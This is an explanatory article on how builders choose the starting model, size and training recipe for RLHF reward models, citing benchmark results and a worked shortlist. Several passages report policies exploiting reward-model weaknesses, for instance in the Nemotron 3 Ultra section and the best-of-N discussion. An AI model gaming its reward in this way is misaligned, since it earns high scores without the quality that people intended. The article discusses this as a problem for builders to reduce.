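# Choosing the base model and input format of a reward model in RLHF

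## How a language model becomes a reward model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these judgements, then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the method relies on comparisons because qualities such as politeness, tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

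A reward model is a language model with a different output layer. Its builder chooses an existing model to start from and decides how to write each prompt and answer as input. Both choices affect the scores the reward model gives.

### The RLHF pipeline

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. Lambert's *Training Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI started with a model pretrained only to predict text and trained it further on roughly 10,000 example answers to instructions. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces an SFT model. People then compared answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons, starting from the SFT model. Finally, the SFT model answered 31,000 prompts while reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward model's score. The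 model being adjusted in this step is called the policy.

A finished reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N raises the chance that the batch contains a good answer, but Liu and colleagues point out that it also raises the chance of finding an answer that scores well only because of an error in the reward model.

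Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT and many later systems, works in rounds. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each answer. PPO then makes the answers that scored higher than expected more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far one update can shift the probabilities. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected score.

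Left alone, this loop would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that the policy started as, usually the SFT model. For prompts x and answers y, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and β sets the price of moving. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, used β = 0.05 for their PPO runs. At that price, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model costs 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 reward points.

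The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.05, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by e²⁰, or close to 500 million. Real runs stop well short of that optimum, but a small error in the reward could do a lot of damage if the optimisation went on long enough.

### Replacing the output layer

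A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer. The list has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and 8,192 in the 70B version. In ordinary use, the output layer converts the hidden state at the current position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next.

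To make a reward model, the builder removes that layer and attaches a scalar head. The head is a single linear layer that multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives working code for this. The code runs the model on the prompt followed by the answer, finds the last non-padding token, and applies the head to the hidden state there. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at each token reflects only that token and the ones before it, so only the end of the sequence reflects the whole answer. The last token is often the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, one of several special tokens that can be mishandled.

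For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the head adds 4,097 parameters to the several billion that come from the base model. If the builder froze those billions and trained only the head, training would reduce to logistic regression on the differences between hidden states, as Liu and colleagues show. The head could then use only information already present in the hidden states. In practice, builders train most or all of the weights together with the head, so the hidden states can also change to suit the task.

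Lambert says the most common practice is to train a reward model for one epoch, a single pass through the comparisons, because more passes risk overfitting. That rule now looks less firm, since Malik and colleagues trained eight of their eighteen best reward models for two epochs.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Human labels say which answer is better and give no target score, so the training loss has to work from differences. The standard choice goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. They gave each item a positive strength p and assumed that item A beats item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, turns this into

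P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. The loss for one labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people actually chose:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2.4 and the rejected answer a score of 1.4. The difference, called the margin, is 1.0. The implied probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(1.0), about 73%, and the loss is −log 0.731, about 0.31.

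| Margin | Implied preference for the chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin equals minus the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. The size of this slope scales each pair's effect on the weights. It is 0.73 at a margin of −1.0, 0.27 at 1.0, and close to zero at 3.0. Disagreement among raters also limits the margin. If 73% of raters prefer A and 27% prefer B, the average loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1.0, so we can check a reward model's calibration by comparing its implied percentages with the real ones.

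Adding a constant c to both scores doesn't change the margin, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 therefore give the same 73% preference probability and the same loss as 2.4 and 1.4. Since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, c can differ from prompt to prompt, and no amount of comparison data will reveal it. A score of 5 on a cooking question and 3 on a legal question therefore does not show that the cooking answer is better. The term b in the scalar head also receives no training signal from this loss, because it shifts every score equally.

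For most uses, shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount does no harm. Best-of-N ranks answers to one prompt, so the shift doesn't change the winner. In the exact solution of the KL objective, the shift multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, depends on the same cancellation. It solves the equation for r in terms of the policy, which leaves an unknown constant for each prompt that drops out of every comparison. Doubling the scores, however, turns a margin of 1.0 into 2.0, raises the implied preference probability from 73% to 88%, and has the same effect on the policy's optimum as halving β.

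Raters often rank several answers at once. The InstructGPT team collected between four and nine answers per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert reports that shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. The team instead averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt, so a prompt with nine answers did not outweigh one with four.

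### Two meanings of "base model"

Writers on RLHF use "base model" in two senses. In Lambert's description of the InstructGPT recipe, it means a pretrained model that has had no instruction training. Malik and colleagues use it for any model they attached the scalar head to, as in "different post-trained base models". Most of these had already had a good deal of further training. Some were SFT models, and others were instruct models, meaning a publisher's finished chat models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The same paper mentions "Llama 3.1 8B Base", which is a base model in Lambert's sense.

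The advice to "choose a strong base model" is ambiguous, because some people use "base model" to mean a model that has only learned to predict text, while others use it to mean the saved weights from which reward-model training begins, whatever training they have had. "Pretrained model" is a clearer name for the first, and "starting checkpoint" is a clearer name for the second.

### Generative reward models

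Some reward models, called generative reward models, keep the language model's original output layer and write out a judgement. The one in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) takes a conversation and two candidate replies, reasons in text about the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then writes a helpfulness score for each reply and a ranking score for the pair. Generative models need more compute to run because they write text before giving a score, and their scores vary more from one run to the next. However, they seem harder to exploit and seem to improve more with size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved only slightly up to 70 billion, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Developers also choose different starting checkpoints. NVIDIA started with a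 reasoning model from another publisher, Alibaba's Qwen3, for Nemotron 3 Nano, whereas the team behind *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) started with its own SFT model and trained it on preference pairs with a loss similar to the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Learned rewards beside checkable ones in 2026

Much of the reinforcement learning in 2026 uses no reward model. If a program can check the answer to a task, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests, the program can supply the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, uses very little compute, and is much harder to fool than a learned scorer. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so the guide accepts learned rewards for it despite their drawbacks. Liu and colleagues, writing from a statistical perspective,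 similarly call checkable rewards complementary to RLHF, since such rewards capture only a narrow part of quality and leave out tone, style and much of safety.

Recent systems divide the work this way but differ in how they handle the learned half. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which departs furthest from the classic design, reports using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and no scalar reward models for the rest. Instead, the policy itself acts as a generative judge guided by written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps a mixture of rules, models that score outcomes directly, and generative judges. It reports that the direct scorers give steady signals and train efficiently but are easier to exploit, while the generative judges are harder to exploit but give less steady signals and train less efficiently. *Cross-Domain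 Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (August 2026) still trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on preference pairs for its search tasks.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) bears most directly on the choice of starting checkpoint. It describes one large training stage with checkable rewards, followed by specialist models whose skills the final model absorbs. The chat specialist was trained with RLHF. NVIDIA observed that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller or weaker, and that generative reward models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. It therefore built a new generative reward model from the SFT version of Ultra itself. A scalar head is no longer the default at the frontier, but a generative reward model still needs a starting checkpoint.

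### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Much of the evidence on starting checkpoints comes from two benchmarks. RewardBench, which Lambert and others released in 2024, pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2, which covers six domains, to be harder than the first RewardBench. In most of the benchmark, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model must give the right answer the highest score, so random guessing earns 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, which lowers the risk that a model was trained on them.

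| Domain | Prompts | What a good reward model must score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The answer that obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that rightly declines, against three that comply |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on the user's question |
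| Ties | 102 | Every valid answer, above every invalid one |

The Ties domain is scored differently from the others. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model earns credit for scoring all of them above all the wrong ones, with further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. Generative models can also be tested, either by picking the best of the four answers or by rating each one separately, and the better result is published.

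Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. In the 2025 results, the best dedicated reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, averaged 76.7% but scored only 37.2% on precise instruction following.

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects answers much better than they predict how well it works in PPO. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The models' average results on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. In PPO, low scores identified the poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers barely helped because they did not share the policy's lineage, which is one reason builders often start a reward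 model from the policy's own model family.

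## Choosing the model family, training stage and size

Preference training mostly teaches a model to score responses using knowledge from earlier training. A few thousand labelled pairs are too few to teach calculus, so a reward model that can detect a wrong step in a calculus solution gets most of that ability from its starting checkpoint. Developers choose a checkpoint by family (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and so on), by how much post-training it has had, and by size. All three affect benchmark accuracy, but the best choice often depends on the training recipe.

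### Model family

In December 2024, half of the top thirty reward models on RewardBench had started from a Llama 3 model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested whether other base models would produce more accurate reward models. They trained 40 chat models from ten publishers on HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rate and compare pairs of answers. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 10.3 billion parameters, the largest size the team's hardware could train.

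Ahrabian and colleagues trained each model with two methods, one epoch with the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs and two epochs of regression on the ratings. Annotators had rated every answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the regression model learned to predict all five ratings by minimising the squared error. They combined the five predictions into one reward, using the weights that best identified the preferred answers in a validation set. For every model and method, they searched over ten learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights), so a model was unlikely to do worse than another just because a shared learning rate didn't suit it.

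The table compares the Llama 3 model in each size group with the best model in that group. The scores are accuracy on the original RewardBench.

| Size group | Training | Llama 3 start | Best start | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B: 67.8 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: 78.6 | 10.8 |
| Under 3B | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 1B: 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B: 69.9 | 14.3 |
| 3B to 6B | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B: 77.7 | Qwen 2.5 3B: 80.8 | 3.1 |
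| 3B to 6B | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 3B: 56.9 | Qwen 2.5 3B: 70.5 | 13.6 |
| 6B and over | Regression | Llama 3.1 8B: 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B: 88.1 | 4.9 |
| 6B and over | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B: 68.7 | Qwen 2.5 7B: 76.1 | 7.4 |

The paper gives these gains as "3% to 14%", which matches percentage points, since a gain of 14.3 on a score of 55.6 would be 26% in relative terms. Some of the largest gain is due to size, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2 billion. But Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is much closer in size to the Llama model, beat it by about 11 points under both kinds of training.

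The loss changed the ranking a great deal. Falcon3 10B, the largest of the forty models, came third with regression, at 85.9, but scored only 57.7 with Bradley-Terry. Fourteen of the forty Bradley-Terry models scored below 60. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with this loss, probably in large part because of the amount of data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), who collected the comparisons for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, discarded those on which annotators disagreed or showed no overall preference. That left 6,766 training pairs, or about 106 updates per epoch at 64 pairs per update. The validation set has only 352 pairs, so accuracy on it has a standard error of more than two points, and using it to choose the best of ten learning rates involves some luck.

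For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained about 120 Bradley-Terry models. They combined 270,000 preference pairs from the data for Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, with 80,000 pairs from a dataset by the Chinese company Skywork. With both datasets, the model that started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 73.3 on RewardBench 2, and the one that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8. That half-point gap is smaller than the one-point gap between two of their Llama runs with the same listed settings.

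The differences between the families were much clearer in individual domains. Qwen led by 71.6 to 61.7 on maths, while Llama led by 89.6 to 79.8 on safety and by 90.7 to 81.4 on staying on topic. Qwen also scored higher on maths than the study's two 70B models, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (69.9) and Tulu 3 70B SFT (67.8). But the maths domain has only 183 prompts, so Qwen's lead over Llama 70B is just three questions. It is safer to say that Qwen matched models ten times its size. That result also depended on the training data, since Qwen scored only 64.5 on maths after training on the Tulu pairs alone.

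The largest dataset gives yet another ranking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained Bradley-Terry models on 26 million curated pairs, starting from several families. These are some of their scores, with the average taken over seven reward-model benchmarks:

| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 78.1 | 82.8 |
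| Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 67.2 | 75.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B trailed both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on HelpSteer2 but is well ahead here. Qwen 2.5 7B scored six points lower on RewardBench 2 than it had with Malik and colleagues' much smaller dataset. The reason isn't clear, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues used one learning rate for all their final runs, which may have suited some families better than others. The Qwen family was again relatively strong in maths. Qwen3 8B scored 77.0 on the maths domain, one question behind Llama 3.1 8B's 77.6, but trailed it by 17 points on precise instruction following.

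The best model family depends on the training data and the loss. A family's strengths in particular subjects seem more stable than its overall rank. Families also differ in the values they pass on to a reward model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) estimates that reducing one such difference between Gemma and Llama takes 100,000 or more preference pairs.

### Training stage

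Most publishers release only a pretrained model and a finished instruct model. The Allen Institute, which built Tulu 3 8B on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, also released the intermediate checkpoints, so the model is available after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Ahrabian et al. and Malik et al. both trained reward models from these checkpoints.

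| Starting checkpoint | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The scores in the two columns aren't comparable, because RewardBench 2 is harder. Ahrabian and colleagues report a 15.5% gain from SFT. Unlike their figures for model families, this is a relative gain, equal to 11.3 points. The "3–5%" drop they report for the stages after SFT is also relative, equal to 2.6 points after DPO and 4.0 after reinforcement learning. Their stage scores come from the regression models. The Bradley-Terry versions scored far lower, at 62.1, 58.6 and 58.8 for the three Tulu stages, but SFT was still the best starting point.

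In both studies, every post-trained starting model beat the pretrained one. In RewardBench 2, Qwen's 7B instruct model also beat its pretrained counterpart, 73.3 to 68.2. The pattern also seems to hold for larger models. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found Llama 3.1 70B Instruct a better starting model than either pretrained Llama 3.1 70B or NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B. The gain is largest where chat training is most relevant. In Ahrabian and colleagues' tests, SFT raised accuracy on safety from 64.7 to 84.9 and on Chat Hard, a set of conversations with subtly flawed answers, from 53.7 to 70.8. Accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed because the pretrained model already scored 93.9.

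The studies differ over what happens after SFT. Ahrabian and colleagues saw a steady decline, and Malik and colleagues saw almost no change. Comparing the SFT start with the start taken after reinforcement learning, skill by skill, clears up part of the disagreement:

| Skill | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting subtly flawed or off-topic answers | 70.8 → 65.6 | 88.9 → 84.8 |
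| Safety | 84.9 → 83.5 | 89.8 → 86.4 |
| Reasoning (maths and code in RewardBench, maths in RewardBench 2) | 85.8 → 78.5 | 57.9 → 61.7 |
| Factuality | not included | 73.3 → 76.4 |

Accuracy fell on safety and on flawed answers in both studies. The overall results differ because the benchmarks test different skills. Reasoning counts for a quarter of the RewardBench score, and it fell by seven points. RewardBench 2 has no coding domain and adds a factuality domain, in which the later checkpoint did better. Ahrabian and colleagues were surprised by the fall in reasoning, since the last Tulu stage trains mathematical skill directly. They suggest that the many coding questions in that category may explain the fall.

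The amount of data may explain some of the rest. Malik and colleagues had dozens of times as much preference data as HelpSteer2 contains, and more preference training should shrink the difference between starting checkpoints. In their runs with only the 80,000 Skywork pairs, the SFT start scored 66.7 and the reinforcement-learning start 65.2, but with all 350,000 pairs the reinforcement-learning start was ahead by half a point. These gaps are about as large as the noise between repeat runs, so they are only weak evidence that more data shrinks the difference.

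The number of epochs explains less, because Ahrabian and colleagues trained their regression models for two epochs and Malik and colleagues kept the better of one or two for each starting model. Training settings still matter more than the choice among the Tulu stages. When the SFT model was trained on the Tulu pairs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a second epoch raised the RewardBench 2 score from 60.0 to 63.5 and a third lowered it to 61.9. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the score fell from 55.6 after one epoch to 52.9 after two and 49.8 after three. A builder with time for only a few runs would do better to use them to tune the learning rate before comparing SFT with DPO.

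Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has the same pretraining as the Tulu models and has also had preference training, yet it beat all of them by at least four points on RewardBench 2. On RewardBench it scored one point below Tulu SFT. The content of post-training seems to matter at least as much as the stage at which it stopped, and a builder can't tell from the label "instruct" what post-training the publisher did.

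Researchers in 2026 still train reward models from both base and post-trained models. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses Phi-3.5-mini-instruct alongside Qwen3 4B and 8B, while *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) attaches scalar heads to Qwen3 base models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. For an ordinary reward model, the evidence favours starting from a post-trained model.

### Size

OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for all its InstructGPT policies in 2022, including the largest, which had 175 billion parameters and was about thirty times the size of the reward model. It chose the smaller reward model because this saved compute and because training a 175B reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as the value function in PPO.

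Larger reward models are usually more accurate, though. When Malik and colleagues moved from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to the 70B version, the RewardBench 2 score rose from 72.8 to 76.1. For Tulu 3 SFT, it rose from 68.2 to 72.2. The Llama gain came from factuality (74.3 to 81.3), maths (61.7 to 69.9) and questions with several valid answers (76.4 to 88.3). Scores for precise instruction following, safety and staying on topic fell slightly.

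Size seems to help more when labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the same small set of HelpSteer2 comparisons that Ahrabian and colleagues used for an 8B model. Trained with Bradley-Terry, the 70B model scored 91.5 on RewardBench and the 8B model scored 68.7. With regression on all five ratings, they scored 92.4 and 83.2. Bradley-Terry was therefore 0.9 points behind regression at 70B and 14.5 points behind at 8B. The teams tuned their runs separately, so the difference isn't purely one of size. A larger model doesn't have to make training less stable, although it did for OpenAI in 2022.

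Good data can make up for a small model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.7B model that averaged 75.2 across their seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier 70B model, though it was still behind on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. About 290,000 of their curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the older 70B model's average. In their Qwen3 series, RewardBench 2 scores rose by 7.0 points from 0.6B to 1.7B and by 7.2 from 1.7B to 4B, but by only 2.7 from 4B to 8B. The Llama series was still improving quickly at 8B, where it scored 9.4 points higher than at 3B.

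As reward models get larger, the compute needed to train them rises faster than their scores. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours per epoch for an 8B reward model and 1,280 GPU-hours for each 70B one. One 70B run therefore uses as much compute as twenty epochs at 8B, enough for a decent search over learning rates and model families. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB of memory at 70B and 16 GB at 8B. Speed is less of a problem during reinforcement learning than one might expect from these numbers, because a scalar reward model reads each finished answer in one pass while the policy has to write it token by token. Running RewardBench 2 took about 8 minutes for a typical 8B model and 30 minutes for a typical 70B one.

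It can be worth making a reward model larger than its policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B to judge which of two stories was better. They used these judges to train creative-writing policies with online DPO, which applies DPO to fresh pairs of the policy's own answers. A separate 32B judge compared the resulting stories to give each policy an Elo rating. For a 4B policy trained with judges that gave only a verdict, the best rating rose from 1488 with a 4B judge to 1549 with an 8B judge and 1719 with a 14B judge.

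Across their runs with such judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of about 176. A policy with a 136-point lead would win about 69% of comparisons. The pattern was less regular for judges that reasoned before answering, where the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one. All the models, including the 32B judge, came from the Qwen3 family. The rewards were written verdicts, so a reward model with a scalar head might not gain as much from size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used a different training method and also found smooth gains from size, with validation loss falling as a power law in the number of parameters.

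These results suggest that InstructGPT's ratio of reward model size to policy size reflected the conditions of its time rather than a general rule. NVIDIA also had trouble with large policies exploiting smaller reward models, which is another reason not to make the reward model much smaller than the policy.

### Shortlisting from published benchmarks

Training a reward model from every available checkpoint would take too much compute. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU-hours on forty models, none of them very large. They therefore asked whether a chat model's published benchmark results could predict how good a reward model it would become.

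Several of 33 common benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with RewardBench scores, in a comparison that also included each model's parameter count and number of training tokens. The best overall was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool language models.

A correlation of 0.8 mostly reflects the difference between weak and strong models, and is too low to choose reliably among the best. The forty regression models' scores ranged from 53.9 to 88.1, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The typical prediction error is therefore 8 × √(1 − 0.8²), or nearly 5 points, while the best five models were all within 4 points of one another. A benchmark can predict that Gemma 2 9B will beat Falcon3 1B, but not whether it will beat Qwen 2.5 7B.

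Ahrabian and colleagues measured this problem with a quantity they call coverage:

coverage at k = (number of models in both top-k lists) / k

Coverage compares two rankings of the same chat models, one by benchmark score and the other by the accuracy of the reward models trained from them. If a benchmark's top five includes two of the five models that produced the most accurate reward models, its coverage at 5 is 0.4. To stay in the main comparison, a benchmark needed a coverage of at least 0.4 at 5 and 0.7 at 10, and many failed. A builder who trained only the top five models on a benchmark that barely passed could miss three of the five best starting models.

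Combining benchmarks worked better. Ahrabian and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. It kept five features:

- MBPP+, a set of short Python problems
- HumanEval+, another set of Python problems with extra tests
- ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hateful statements
- IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions
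- the number of parameters

For shortlists of five to ten models, the combined prediction improved coverage by an average of 18% over the benchmark with the highest correlation. This figure is probably optimistic, because coverage was measured on the same forty models used to fit the final regression. Adding estimates of what kinds of text each model had seen in pretraining cut the average error from 3.2 points to 1.7. These estimates were based on the probability each model gave to samples of code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site.

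The five features also depend on the benchmark the regression was predicting. RewardBench tests code, safety and chat, and the regression kept tests of code, safety and instruction following. A builder who needs a reward model for medical questions should instead use medical and factual benchmarks to discard weak candidates, then do a training run to choose among the strong ones.

### A worked shortlist

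Suppose a builder wants a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from a maths tutor model. The builder has 100,000 preference pairs and 2,000 hours on A100s, the GPUs that Malik and colleagues used, and might later use the same reward model to train the tutor with PPO.

A 70B run would take 1,280 of those hours and leave enough for only eleven epochs at 8B. If the one large run went badly, the builder couldn't repeat it. It makes more sense to begin with several smaller candidates:

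| Candidate | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | The Qwen family has done well on maths under two quite different recipes |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | It had the highest scores with 26 million pairs |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | It was the best of forty starts with regression on a small dataset |
| The tutor's own SFT model, also about 8B | It shares the policy's lineage |
| Qwen3 4B | It costs about half as much to run as the 8B version |

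The named models date from 2024 and 2025, so the builder should add any newer instruct model of similar size that does well on maths benchmarks, and keep one of the older models for comparison.

Training the four larger candidates for one epoch at each of three learning rates would take about 768 GPU-hours, based on Malik and colleagues' figure of 64 per epoch. The 4B model would add about 96. Reasonable learning rates are 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, since 2 × 10⁻⁵ did badly in their sweep. The builder can then train the best two candidates for two epochs each, with two random seeds, for at most another 512 GPU-hours. That leaves more than 600 GPU-hours for sampling answers and for a run that fails.

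The main test should use the tutor's own questions. For each question, the tutor writes 16 answers, the reward model picks one, and the builder checks whether it is correct. Picking an answer at random gives the baseline. With 1,000 held-out questions and accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 3.2 on the 183 maths questions in RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 is still useful for catching a candidate that is good at maths but has become worse at judging safety.

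The builder should also train the leading candidate on half of the pairs and compare its accuracy with the full run's. If accuracy is still rising quickly between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, more labels may be a better use of money than a larger model. If it has levelled off, a larger model is the next thing to try.

For PPO, the builder should keep considering a reward model initialized from the tutor's own SFT checkpoint, even if it scores a few points lower than the alternatives, because reward models from outside the policy's lineage did poorly in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. Saving checkpoints during reward model training also helps, because Raychev and colleagues found that a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. For best-of-16 alone, the builder should choose Qwen3 4B if it scores within a point or two of the 8B models, because a smaller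 model needs less compute to score sixteen answers for every student question.

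## Training on cheaper preference data before the human labels

The models on that shortlist can write answers but can't yet score them. Before training on the human labels, a builder can train the chosen model on comparisons that cost little to collect. The model then starts the final stage with some ability to score, and training on the human labels only has to adjust that ability.

### Preference-model pretraining at Anthropic

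Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced this stage at Anthropic and called it preference-model pretraining ("preference model" is another name for a reward model). They collected about 8.3 million comparisons from public websites:

- Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites (5.8 million pairs): two answers to the same question. The preferred one had more upvotes, with a bonus if the questioner had accepted it.
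- Wikipedia (1.4 million pairs): a passage before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. The repaired version was the preferred one.
- Reddit (1.1 million pairs): two comment threads that differ only in the final comment. The preferred thread ended with the comment that had more upvotes.

They turned each ranked pair into two simpler pairs for pretraining. If answer A had beaten answer B, the model learned to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". After further training on 500 labelled pairs, this model was about 5 points more accurate than one pretrained directly on the rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the gap was about 2 points.

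Askell and colleagues think rankings transfer less well because the model has to unlearn some of the forum's ordering. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in a random order. Pretraining on a mildly shuffled version helped a model learn the true order, but a heavily shuffled version was worse than no pretraining.

With 500 labelled pairs, the extra training stage clearly raised accuracy across seven tasks, but only in models with more than about a billion parameters. The gain was smaller with 5,000 pairs. Most of the tasks were only loosely related to RLHF. Five tested ethical judgement, one asked for the most sensible continuation of a short description, and only the summarisation task used people's preferences between answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nevertheless put all their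 reward models through this stage before training them on crowdworkers' comparisons.

### Newer sources of cheap comparisons

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, returned to forum votes with more data and larger models. They first trained a separate Qwen 2.5 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3, so the subject of the questions seems to matter less than the site they come from. They then used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to train Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. Each pair was a question with two answers, and the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) counted as preferred.

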